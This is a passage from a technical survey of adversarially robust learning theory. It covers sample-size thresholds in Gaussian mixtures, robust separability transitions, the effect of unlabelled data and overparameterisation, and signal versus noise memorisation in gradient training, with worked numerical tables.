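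On a clean input, the errors in the weights w have random signs and largely cancel. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, chooses the direction of each change based on the sign of the corresponding weight, so every error in w adds to the damage. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) compare the sizes of the signal and this damage in *Kernels, Data & Physics*. The signal contributes about d to the score, while the attack on the noisy part of w removes about εd·σ/√n. The signal is larger when n is well above ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

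### A worked ℓ∞ case

The following figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from published results. They assume d = 10⁶, every coordinate of μ equal to 1, σ = d^(1/4) ≈ 31.6 and ε = 1/4. A classifier that knows μ has robust error Φ(−23.7), which is effectively zero, so any failure comes from a lack of data.

| n | Clean error, averaging | Robust error, averaging | Lowest robust error of any learner |
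|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 99.9% | 44% |
| 20 | 0.0005% | 97% | 26% |
| 42 | below 10⁻⁹ | 48% | 3% |
| 60 | below 10⁻⁹ | 11% | 0.3% |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.06% | below 0.001% |

At n = 20, the averaging classifier misclassifies about five in a million clean inputs, but the attacker can cause it to misclassify 97% of inputs. This robust error is higher than the 50% of a classifier that gives every input the same answer, because the attacker succeeds against both classes. At n = 60, the robust error falls to 11%.

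The last column applies to a mean with independent standard normal coordinates, as in the lower bound, and comes from combining the lower-bound proof with the attacker's problem from the previous section. The errors listed for the averaging classifier also hold for such a mean, to the precision shown. Given the training data, the learner faces a Gaussian mixture with centres m and −m, so the best robust classifier ignores coordinates in which the estimated signal is weaker than ε. The averaging classifier keeps these coordinates, although they help the attacker more than the classifier.

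The best learner's advantage over averaging grows with the dimension. For a fixed ε and large d, its robust error falls once n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d, which matches the lower bound. The log factor between the two theorems is therefore due to averaging, at least for means of this kind. Both learners still need far more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy.

### How the transition narrows

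For the averaging classifier in this example, the quantity inside Φ is

d^(1/4) · (ε·E|1 + sZ| − 1) / √(1 + s²), with s² = √d/n

where Z is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average. Apart from the factor d^(1/4), the expression depends only on ε and n/√d. It is zero, and the robust error is 50%, at n ≈ 0.0415·√d when ε = 1/4. For small ε, the crossing is near n = (2/π)ε²√d, so halving the budget divides the required number of examples by about four.

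The factor d^(1/4) makes the transition sharper. Φ falls from near 1 to near 0 as its argument goes from about 2 to about −2, and the larger d is, the smaller the relative change in n that this takes:

| d | n at 90% robust error | n at 50% | n at 10% | Ratio of last to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 26 | 41 | 61 | 2.4 |
| 10⁸ | 361 | 415 | 472 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁰ | 3,970 | 4,150 | 4,320 | 1.09 |

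In the limit, robust error jumps from 1 to 0 at n = 0.0415·√d. This is a strict phase transition with an explicit constant, but it applies to one classifier and one family of means. At this boundary, the number of examples per dimension, n/d, tends to zero as d grows. The patch-model convention defines SNR as ‖μ‖/(σ√d), which equals d^(−1/4) here. Therefore n·SNR² equals n/√d, and the boundary lies at n·SNR² ≈ 0.04.

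### A worked ℓ2 case

Under an ℓ2 attack, the formula has a simple geometric meaning. Write q = n·SNR². In high dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the averaging classifier w and the true signal μ is close to √(q/(1 + q)), and the robust error becomes

Φ( (‖μ‖/σ) · ( ε/‖μ‖ − √(q/(1 + q)) ) )

The robust error drops below 50% when the cosine exceeds ε/‖μ‖. Solving for q gives the condition

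n·SNR² > ε² / (‖μ‖² − ε²)

A larger attack thus requires w to point more nearly along μ, and the requirement becomes infinite as ε approaches ‖μ‖, where the attacker can erase the signal. The next table, also a calculation, evaluates the condition and translates it into numbers of examples for d = 10⁶, ‖μ‖ = 1,000 and σ = 31.6, as in the ℓ∞ case:

| ε/‖μ‖ | n·SNR² at 50% robust error | n at 50% | n at 1% |
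|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | – | – | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 333 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 4,260 | 18,200 |

Robustness to a budget of 0.05‖μ‖ takes about three times as many examples as clean accuracy, a budget of 0.5‖μ‖ takes about 90 times as many, and 0.9‖μ‖ takes over 3,000 times as many. Zhang and colleagues use the smallest of these relative sizes in their main experiments. The constant in a condition such as n·SNR² = Ω(1) depends on the budget, so the condition doesn't show this increase.

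The ℓ2 case also provides a check on the ℓ∞ case. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/4 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 250, so an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 250 can make all the same changes and more. The classifier should therefore need more examples against the ℓ2 attacker, and it needs about 67 instead of 41 to bring the robust error down to 50%.

The transition's location depends on n·SNR², and its sharpness depends on ‖μ‖/σ. When ε = 0.5‖μ‖, doubling n·SNR² from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the robust error from 94% to 1% if ‖μ‖ = 30σ, but only from 56% to 41% if ‖μ‖ = 3σ. At ‖μ‖ = 3σ, even unlimited data cannot bring the error below 6.7%.

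### A smooth rate near the optimum

Dan and colleagues study how far a trained classifier's robust error lies above the lowest possible value, Φ(−r/2), where r is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio (AdvSNR), the separation that remains after the attack. They call this difference the excess risk. Their result is a minimax rate, meaning that it describes the best learner on the hardest distribution with a given r. Up to lower-order factors in r, the rate is

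excess risk ≈ e^(−r²/8) · d/n

This is a smooth function of n. Doubling the number of examples halves the excess risk, and no threshold appears.

The upper bound comes from a practical procedure that estimates the mean and covariance from the training data, solves the attacker's problem with these estimates, and subtracts the resulting shift from the estimated mean before computing the weights. Unlike the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues, the result covers any noise covariance and any attack whose allowed perturbations form a symmetric convex set, including all ℓp norms with p ≥ 1.

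To prove the lower bound, Dan and colleagues start from an ordinary classification problem with separation r and move the two centres apart by a shift within the attack budget. They choose the shift so that the attacker's best move is to undo it. Learning a robust classifier for the new problem is therefore at least as hard as learning an ordinary classifier for the old one, whose minimax rate was already known.

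The attack increases the excess risk at every n. With ‖μ‖ = 3, σ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, it lowers r from 6 to 4, which increases the factor e^(−r²/8) about twelvefold. When ‖μ‖ and the budget are both large, the increase in excess risk can be exponential in d.

The smooth rate and the sharp transition are compatible because they describe different ranges of n. The proof of the upper bound expands the error around the optimal classifier. This expansion is accurate only when the estimated mean and covariance are close to the true ones, which requires n to be much larger than d. In the worked ℓ∞ case, d is a million, r is 47, and the transition happens at about 41 examples. Applying the upper-bound rate at n = 42 would give an excess risk of about 10⁻¹¹⁶, while the averaging classifier's robust error is 48%.

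The ℓ2 formula for the averaging classifier produces both behaviours. It gives the abrupt drop when n·SNR² is small and ‖μ‖/σ is large. When n is large, the cosine falls short of 1 by about 1/(2n·SNR²), and the excess risk shrinks in proportion to e^(−r²/8)·d/n. With ‖μ‖ = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 1, the robust error is about 1 percentage point above its floor of 2.3% at n = d, and about 0.09 points above it at n = 10d.

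Simple averaging does not achieve this rate for every attack. As n grows, its weights approach μ, which can be a poor choice under an ℓ∞ attack, as in the earlier example with 101 coordinates. Dan and colleagues simulated a 50-dimensional mixture with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, in which one coordinate carries most of the signal and the other 49 each have a signal of exactly 0.1. The excess risk of averaging levelled off above zero, while that of their procedure kept falling. If the first coordinate of μ is 1.1, the formula gives a limiting excess risk of about 4 percentage points for averaging. In the worked ℓ∞ case, all coordinates of μ are equal, so μ is also the best robust direction and the excess risk of averaging does not level off above zero.

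### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

The theorems so far count labelled examples. Three groups working independently in 2019 showed that most of the labels are unnecessary in this model. A general inequality from Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, suggests why. An attack can succeed only if the classifier is already wrong on the clean input or if some allowed change alters its answer, so

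robust error ≤ clean error + P[ some allowed change alters the prediction ]

The second term does not involve the true label, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. The first term does require labels, but a learner needs few of them to classify clean inputs accurately.

In the Gaussian mixture, Zhai and colleagues estimate the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. The variance is σ² + d along μ and σ² in every perpendicular direction, so with enough inputs the estimate lies close to the direction of μ or −μ. One labelled example then determines the sign. They prove that one label and on the order of d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1% for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1/2.

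Self-training needs fewer inputs. Carmon and colleagues average the labelled examples to get a rough classifier, use it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then average those inputs with their assigned labels. Many assigned labels are wrong, but the errors do little damage because they shrink the signal without changing its direction. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the signal in the final average is (1 − 2p)μ instead of μ. More inputs still reduce the noise around it, as they do with true labels.

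Their theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% from n₀ labelled inputs, enough for a clean error of one third, and 288·ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled inputs. With labelled data alone, 4·ε²√(n₀d) inputs suffice for the corresponding guarantee. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) prove a similar result in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* for a single label and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs, when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32.

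Using unlabelled inputs instead of labelled ones can increase the required sample size by much less than the factor of 72 between those constants. In the worked ℓ∞ case, a classifier trained on one example mislabels 16% of the inputs, which reduces the signal to 0.68μ. By a calculation like the earlier one, self-training then reaches 50% robust error at about 89 unlabelled inputs, compared with 41 labelled ones.

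The unlabelled inputs have to come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues consider a collection in which a fraction α of the inputs contains signal and the rest is pure noise. The total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so if half the inputs are irrelevant, self-training needs four times as many in total and twice as many relevant ones. They prove that this scaling is necessary for their procedure.

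Unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed, but not the order of the total number of inputs. A learner with labels can discard them, so the lower bound for labelled data also applies to any mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, and the total must still be at least of order ε²√d/log d. Unlabelled data also cannot reduce the robust error below Φ(−r/2), since that bound holds even for a learner that knows the distribution completely.

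## The sampling ratio at which training data stop being robustly separable

The averaging classifier has an explicit formula for its weights, so its robust error takes only a short calculation. Adversarial training finds its weights by minimising a loss, and they have no such formula. Its behaviour depends on whether some linear classifier can classify every training example correctly under attack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that in the Gaussian mixture this stops being possible at an exact value of the sampling ratio δ = n/d.

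### What separability does to training

The attack lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the dual norm ‖w‖*, so the training data are robustly separable if some w satisfies

yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ − ε‖w‖* > 0 for every training example i

Rescaling w gives an equivalent condition that yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ > 1 for every example and ‖w‖* ≤ 1/ε. A larger attack budget ε therefore lowers the cap on the size of the weights, which leaves fewer classifiers to choose from.

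If the data are robustly separable, scaling up a suitable w brings the adversarial training loss towards zero. Under gradient descent, the weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, the shortest w for which the left-hand side above is at least 1 on every example. If the data are not robustly separable, the loss has a minimum above zero at some finite w. Training can therefore reach an arbitrarily small target loss L₀ only in the separable case.

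### The theorem and its ℓ2 formula

The theorem concerns a limit in which n and d grow together with δ fixed. The ratio ‖μ‖/σ stays within fixed limits, and the budget is a fixed fraction of the length of μ, measured in the attack's norm. Under these conditions there is a critical value δ* such that:

- if δ < δ*, the probability that the training data are robustly separable tends to 1;
- if δ > δ*, that probability tends to 0.

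This is a phase transition in the strict sense. For a general ℓp attack, δ* depends on the direction of μ as well as its length. For an ℓ2 attack on noise with σ = 1, only the length matters:

δ* = max over 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1 of (1 − ρ²) / E[ (ε − ρ‖μ‖ + G)₊² ]

Here G is a standard normal variable, and (t)₊ equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Dividing both ‖μ‖ and ε by σ extends the formula to other noise levels. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi write the formula in terms of θ, and substituting ρ = θ/√(1 + θ²) gives the version above. Their general theorem has a minimum where their worked examples have a maximum, and the maximum is correct because the minimum would always be zero.

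### Where the formula comes from

The variable ρ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the true signal μ. If weights of length 1 were chosen independently of the training set, the attacked score of a training example would be ρ‖μ‖ − ε − G, where G is standard normal noise. The shortfall (ε − ρ‖μ‖ + G)₊ is the amount by which this score falls below zero.

The weights also have a part perpendicular to μ, of length √(1 − ρ²). The inputs contain only noise in those d − 1 directions, so this part doesn't help on new data. But an algorithm can turn it towards the noise in the training examples and so raise their scores. The total squared shortfall over n examples is about n·E[(ε − ρ‖μ‖ + G)₊²], and the perpendicular part can make up a total of about (1 − ρ²)·d. The data are separable if, for some ρ, the amount it can make up exceeds the shortfall. Dividing by d gives the formula for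 δ*.

The tool that makes this comparison exact is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, an extension of an inequality that Gordon published in 1988. To apply it, one rewrites training as a minimisation over the weights w combined with a maximisation over a vector u, which has one entry per training example. The two vectors interact through the n-by-d matrix Z of noise in the data, in a term uᵀZw. The theorem allows a swap:

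uᵀZw is replaced by ‖w‖₂·gᵀu + ‖u‖₂·hᵀw

where g is a random vector with n independent normal entries and h is one with d. If the problem is convex in w and concave in u, both versions have the same optimal value in the limit.

After the swap, w matters only through its component along μ, the length of its perpendicular part, and its dual norm. Sums over the entries of g and h approach their averages as n and d grow. This leaves an optimisation over a few scalars, which a computer solves quickly, and the solution gives both the threshold and the accuracy of the trained classifier. Ordinary classification is easier to analyse this way because one can rotate the data until μ lies along the first axis. This doesn't work for an ℓ∞ attack, since rotating the weights changes their dual norm.

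### Values of δ*

The figures below are calculated from the formula with σ = 1. The fourth column uses the same paper's result that the max-margin classifier's robust error just below δ* is Φ(ε − ρ‖μ‖) at the maximising ρ.

| ‖μ‖ | ε | δ* | Robust error just below δ* | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.70 | 27% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 48% | 31% |
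| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 20.7 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.98 | 13% | 7% |

For example, when d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a linear classifier can fit up to about 1,510 attacked training examples, compared with about 3,700 without the attack.

A stronger attack lowers δ*, and a stronger signal raises it. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi remark that one would expect δ* to fall as the mean vector gets longer, but under their own formula it rises, even if the attack grows in proportion to the signal. Doubling both, from ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5 to ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1, raises δ* from 1.51 to 2.10.

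### Fitting the training set is not the same as generalising

The table shows that δ* is not the boundary of robust generalisation. In the first row the labels are random, and a linear classifier can still fit two examples per dimension. In the row with ‖μ‖ = ε = 1, the attacker can erase the signal, so no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. Yet the training data remain robustly separable up to 0.72 examples per dimension, and the classifier that fits them does worse than chance under attack.

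The two boundaries can also lie far apart in the other direction. In the worked ℓ∞ case of the previous section, with a million dimensions, the averaging classifier's robust error fell to 50% at about 41 examples. In that case the weights w = μ classify a random example correctly under attack except with probability Φ(−23.7), which is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The training set therefore stays robustly separable until n is astronomically large, long after robust generalisation has succeeded. (The ratio ‖μ‖/σ grows with d there, so the theorem itself does not apply.)

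Within the theorem's own setting, nothing abrupt happens to test error on the way up to δ*. Under an ℓ2 attack, the largest budget at which the training data are separable is the ε for which δ* equals the actual n/d, and the maximising ρ at that ε is the cosine of the trained classifier. This gives the errors for ‖μ‖ = 2, again by calculation:

| n/d | Largest separable ε | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
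|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2.5 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.88 | 1.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 2.10 | 1.0 | 6% | 15% |
| 5.98 | 0.5 | 5% | 13% |

Most of the improvement comes early, when the training set is still easy to fit. In the last row, where the training data are about to stop being separable at ε = 0.5, robust error is barely changing and is still about twice its floor of 7%.

### Accuracy on each side under ℓ2 attacks

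Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also derive the exact limits of clean and robust accuracy on both sides of δ*. They check these limits by running gradient descent on mixtures with d = 400 and ‖μ‖ close to 1, averaging 100 trials for each point. The simulated accuracies lie almost exactly on the predicted curves, although the theory is for infinite d.

In the separable regime, adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack does not change clean accuracy. The penalty ε‖w‖₂ depends only on the length of the weight vector w, so the max-margin classifier points in the same direction whatever ε is. Robust accuracy still falls as ε grows, but only because the attack on the test inputs is stronger.

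In the non-separable regime, clean accuracy rises with the training budget at every plotted sampling ratio, probably because the penalty keeps the weights short there. With short weights, the loss is nearly linear over the range of scores in the data. Minimising a linear loss yields the averaging classifier, which aligns better with μ in this setting than the max-margin classifier does. At ‖μ‖ = 1 and δ = 1.51, averaging has a cosine of 0.78 with μ and a robust error of 39% at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.56 and 48% for max-margin. If the budget is large enough, the trained weights shrink to exactly zero and the classifier makes no prediction.

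Clean accuracy always falls as d/n increases, but at different rates on the two sides of the threshold. There is no double descent, the pattern in which test error peaks near the point where a model can just fit its training data and then falls again as the model grows.

### Accuracy on each side under ℓ∞ attacks

Against an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is ε‖w‖₁, which depends on the direction of the weights as well as their length. Adversarial training therefore changes the learned classifier even when the data are separable, and in that case it lowers clean accuracy. Robust accuracy falls almost linearly as ε grows.

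Past the threshold, clean accuracy rises with ε and then falls again, and the turning point depends on δ. Robust accuracy can also recover over some range of ε, depending on δ. The predictions again match simulations closely. Averaging is no longer uniformly better, because for each sampling ratio, adversarial training has higher robust accuracy than averaging above a certain budget.

The best training budget therefore need not equal the attacker's budget at test time. In an example with a test budget of 0.3 (in the paper's normalised units), the training budget that gave the highest robust accuracy fell as δ grew.

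### A steeper fall just after the threshold

A parallel analysis, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020), gives the exact test errors for a training loss with a small penalty on the squared length of the weights. It covers the Gaussian mixture and also generalized linear models, in which the inputs form a single Gaussian cloud and a noisy linear rule assigns the labels.

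In their plots for the mixture under ℓ∞ attacks, clean and robust error keep falling as δ grows, again without double descent. Robust error approaches the lowest level any classifier can reach, and for ℓ2 attacks they prove that it converges to that level as δ tends to infinity. Simulations in 200 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, agree closely with the predictions.

These curves come closest to showing an effect of δ* on test error. Both errors drop steeply at small δ, flatten, and then drop steeply again just after the data stop being robustly separable. The second drop appears in the plots, but no theorem describes its steepness, and error changes continuously through it. Test error improves once the model can no longer fit its training set, which is the opposite of what one might guess.

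Taheri and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that generalized linear models have a threshold for robust separability. They argue that this threshold would have to fall as the budget grows. They also find that the best training budget is usually larger than the attacker's and falls as the amount of data increases, in line with the example above.

### When extra parameters hurt

In these linear models the number of parameters equals the input dimension d, so no experiment on them can separate the effect of adding parameters from the effect of adding dimensions. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate the two with a random-features model, which is a two-layer network with N hidden units. The first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer.

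The task is regression. Each target is a linear function of d normally distributed inputs, with a coefficient vector of length 1, plus noise of variance τ². Training minimises the squared error under an ℓ2 attack, and n, d and N grow in proportion.

The hidden units are non-linear, so the worst perturbation has no exact formula. The analysis gets round this in stages:

- The units compute a shifted ReLU, which is linear on either side of zero. In high dimensions, an attack of fixed length pushes too few units across zero to matter. The attack therefore raises the size of each prediction error by ε times a norm that depends on the weights and on which units are active.
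- That norm is nearly the same for almost every training example, so a single number can stand in for it.
- Gaussian features with matching correlations then replace the random features without changing the limit.
- The convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces what is left to a problem in five scalars.

Without an attack, the resulting curve shows double descent. Error peaks at N/n = 1, where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data, and is lowest when N is infinitely large. Under attack, with three examples per dimension, no noise and attack budgets up to 0.5, error is lowest at a finite N above n, and adding parameters beyond that increases it. The peak also moves to a higher N/n as the budget grows.

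At budgets of 1 or more, error rises to a peak and then declines, but it never falls back below 1 + τ², the error of a model that predicts zero for every input. Adversarial training at these budgets is therefore worse than not training at all. More data per dimension do not solve the problem for large models either. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, error in one of the plotted cases rises with N/n over the entire range.

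The theorem describes a smooth curve with a moving peak and no jump. Because it concerns squared error, it does not give the N at which a classifier's robust error would start to rise. Gradient descent with d = 100 and n = 300 reproduced the predicted curves well.

Extra parameters look less harmful in the set-up of *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026), where d hidden coordinates determine the label and the learner sees p noisy features. If p exceeds d, the first d features are the hidden coordinates plus noise, and the other p − d are noise alone. The attacker changes the hidden coordinates, so it cannot affect the extra features. Weight on those features adds noise to the score but does not help the attacker.

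Here more parameters can improve overall robustness while making the model more vulnerable on some inputs, and some of the trends reverse when p is extremely large. The harm from overparameterisation therefore depends on what the attacker can alter and which error is measured. Neither paper supports a general rule that larger models are less robust.

### Attacks that leave the true label alone

Vilucchio and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a perturbation changes an input's true class, which standard robust error ignores. Some perturbations within the budget push an input across the true class boundary, so the classifier's "mistake" is arguably correct. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the input's true score unchanged. For a linear rule with true weights w⋆, the perturbation must therefore be perpendicular to w⋆.

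A consistent ℓ2 attack can flip the prediction on x exactly when

ε·‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |⟨w, x⟩|

where w⊥ is the part of the learned weights perpendicular to w⋆. This is the same part that fits noise in the derivation of δ*. With more data the learned weights align better with w⋆, w⊥ shrinks relative to w, and consistent attacks lose their force. An unrestricted attacker can use the whole length of w, so perfect alignment would not stop it.

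In the exact curves, all the error measures fall steadily as n/d grows, and the error from consistent attacks falls faster than ordinary robust error. Simulations with d = 500 agree with the theory. There is no threshold. According to the paper, this is because the entries of w⋆ can take any value, so even the best possible estimator is slightly misaligned at every finite n/d, and consistent attacks never vanish completely. If the entries could take only a few discrete values, an estimator might recover w⋆ exactly above a critical n/d, and a sharp transition could appear.

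### Features of unequal strength

In real inputs, some directions vary more than others, and some reveal more about the label. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) model this in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* by dividing the coordinates into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label, exposure to attack and level of protection during training. The labels again come from a noisy linear rule.

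Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that the attacker can push across the decision boundary. Clean error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by π, with an adjustment for label noise. It therefore depends on the overlap between the learned and true weights and on the length of the learned weights. Eight coupled equations, whose inputs include n/d, determine both numbers. Boundary error also depends on a third number, which reflects how far the attacker can shift the score given the learned weights and each block's exposure.

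The solution is another smooth function of n/d. With a single block and plenty of data, every kind of adversarial training performs equally well. With several blocks, performance depends on which directions are protected: protecting some reduces clean accuracy, while protecting others does not. Protecting all directions equally is an effective defence. Conclusions from the round Gaussian mixture, including the finding that ℓ2 training never hurts clean accuracy below δ*, therefore need not hold for structured data.

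All these results assume Gaussian inputs, but they may apply more widely. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024), which derives exact limits of the same type, cites earlier work showing that test error in high dimensions often depends little on the exact distribution of the inputs. Taheri and colleagues also report experiments in which their predictions held for some non-Gaussian data.

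### Exact dynamics when each example is used once

The results so far describe where training ends, while *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses the path it takes under streaming stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a fresh example from a two-class Gaussian mixture, finds its worst ℓ2 perturbation exactly, updates the weights and discards the example. Time is the number of steps divided by d, which equals the sampling ratio n/d because each step uses one new example.

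By the main theorem, as d grows, the adversarial loss on new data approaches a deterministic curve that solves a system of differential equations. Over any fixed time interval, the random deviations from this curve shrink almost as fast as 1/√d. The theorem still holds if the two classes have different means and unequal noise, provided that their covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors.

For regression with squared error and a single class of inputs, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training with a learning rate and a weight penalty that both adapt during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed penalty on the squared length of the weights.

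In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under adversarial training. Ordinary errors are all zero at the solution, so the steps shrink to zero as the weights approach it. An attacker can still create an error on each example there, so the steps shrink to zero only if the learning rate does.

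The learning curves are smooth in n/d. Separability, and therefore the threshold δ*, does not affect them, because the algorithm sees each example only once and never revisits the examples to fit the training set.

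## Learning the signal or memorising the noise during gradient training

Most networks train on the same n examples many times, which gives them a chance to memorise individual examples that an algorithm using each example only once does not have. They can lower the training loss either by learning the class signal μ or by memorising each example's own noise, which does not recur in new inputs. Several theorems show that which of these happens depends on n·SNR², and the reason can be seen from a single gradient step.

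### One gradient step in the patch model

In the patch model of Cao and colleagues, one patch of each input is the signal yμ and the other is a noise vector ξ orthogonal to μ. The simplest convolutional classifier applies one weight vector w to both patches and adds the results, which gives the score ⟨w, yμ⟩ + ⟨w, ξ⟩. Suppose training starts from w = 0 with the logistic loss. Every example then pulls on the weights equally hard, and one step of size η gives

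w = (η/2) · [ μ + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ ]

All n examples push the weights along μ, so μ keeps its full length in the average. The noise vector ξᵢ occurs in example i alone, so it enters with a weight of only 1/n. On training example k, the two patches then add these amounts to the score of the correct class, in units of η/2:

- The signal patch adds ‖μ‖².
- The noise patch adds about σ²d/n, because the weights contain 1/n of a copy of ξₖ, and ‖ξₖ‖² is about σ²d. The other noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to ξₖ. Together they add a random error of about σ²√(d/n), which is smaller as long as n is well below d.

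The ratio of the two contributions is

‖μ‖² / (σ²d/n) = n·‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = n·SNR²

Up to scale, w is the averaging classifier from the Gaussian mixture, and the same quantity determined its robust error. An attacker who can move one patch by an ℓ2 distance τ can lower the score by up to τ‖w‖. Memorised noise makes w longer, which increases this maximum reduction. The next table, calculated from these formulas, uses d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, so the SNR is 0.1. Its last two columns give the smallest τ that flips the prediction on a typical input.

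| n | n·SNR² | Score from signal | Score from own noise | Smallest attack, training example | Smallest attack, new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 100 | 500 | 24.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

Memorising noise raises the scores of the training examples, which protects them, but it does not help with new inputs. The ratio of the last column to the one before it is n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²), which is one sixth at n = 20 and five sixths at n = 500.

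At n = 20, the classifier's clean error is about four in a million, because a new noise patch adds a random term of only about 22 to a signal of 100. Yet a perturbation of length 4.1 flips a typical new input, while erasing the signal itself would take a length of 10. The best perturbation points against w, and five sixths of the squared length of w is noise memorised from the training set, so the perturbation is mostly made of that noise.

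Clean accuracy and robustness thus depend on different combinations of n and SNR. For clean accuracy, the signal ‖μ‖² must exceed the random error σ²√(d/n), so n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) = n·d·SNR⁴ must be large. Robustness to an attack that is a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖ requires n·SNR² to exceed a constant. In the example, n·d·SNR⁴ equals n, so a handful of training examples is enough for clean accuracy, while robustness requires on the order of a hundred.

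### From the first step to a trained network

Later steps can preserve the balance between signal and noise or shift it further towards one of them, depending on the network. Cao and colleagues study a two-layer network whose filters respond to a patch with max(0, z)^q, where z is the filter's inner product with the patch and q > 2. They write each filter as the sum of its random starting value, a multiple of μ, and a multiple of each training noise vector, then track the coefficients of μ and the noise vectors through training.

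The slope of max(0, z)^q increases with z, so a filter that already responds to a patch learns it faster. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the starting weights. A filter's response to the signal starts near σ₀‖μ‖, and its response to a noise patch starts near σ₀σ√d. Ignoring logarithms and the network width, the number of steps that each needs to reach a substantial size is proportional to

signal: 1 / (σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q)

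noise: n / (σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q)

The ratio of the speed of signal learning to the speed of noise memorisation is n·SNR^q. The faster component fits the training examples first, after which the loss gradients shrink and the other component stays near its starting size. If n·SNR^q = Ω̃(1), the network learns the signal, and its test loss is at most 6L₀ + exp(−n²), where L₀ is the target training loss. If n⁻¹·SNR^(−q) = Ω̃(1), the network memorises the noise and its test loss stays above a constant. Both results assume an extremely high dimension d, which for q = 3 must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, up to log factors, where m is the number of filters per class.

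Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace this activation with the ordinary ReLU, max(0, z). Its slope is either 0 or 1, so a strong response no longer speeds up learning. They prove that the signal coefficient stays within constant factors of SNR² times the sum of the n noise coefficients. The ratio of signal to memorised noise on a single example therefore stays at about n·SNR², the same as after the first step, and neither prevents the network from learning the other.

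The resulting condition is the one for clean accuracy in the linear calculation. If labels are wrong with probability β, the test error is at most

β + exp( −n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d) ) when n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d

and at least β + 0.1 when n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d. The theorem also assumes that d is larger than n‖μ‖²/σ² by a constant and a log factor, so n·SNR² has to be small throughout. Both success and failure therefore occur in a region where memorised noise contributes most of the fit to the training examples. Success there is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data almost perfectly and still has low test error. The theorem does not involve an attacker, but the linear calculation suggests that such a network would resist only attacks much smaller than ‖μ‖.

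The network can fit a mislabelled example only by memorising its noise patch, because the signal patch contradicts the label. In the first step, mislabelled examples reduce the push along μ from ‖μ‖² to about (1 − 2β)‖μ‖². They could do more harm later, because a poorly fitted example has a larger loss gradient. Kou and colleagues show that the loss gradients of all the examples stay within a constant factor of one another, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the mislabelled examples if β is small enough.

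They also trained the network on 20 examples with d = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5, σ = 1 and 10% wrong labels. The training loss approached zero and the test error reached 10%, the lowest possible value. Here n·SNR² is 5, so benign overfitting occurred outside the region the theorem covers.

In a transformer too, learning the signal speeds up further learning of the signal. In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study a network with one attention layer, which weights the patches before combining them. Once the network extracts more from the signal patch than from the noise patches, training increases the attention on the signal patch, which makes the network learn the signal faster. They prove that the test loss tends to zero if n·SNR² = Ω(1) and stays above a constant if n⁻¹·SNR⁻² = Ω(1).

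All three results on ordinary training have a success side and a failure side:

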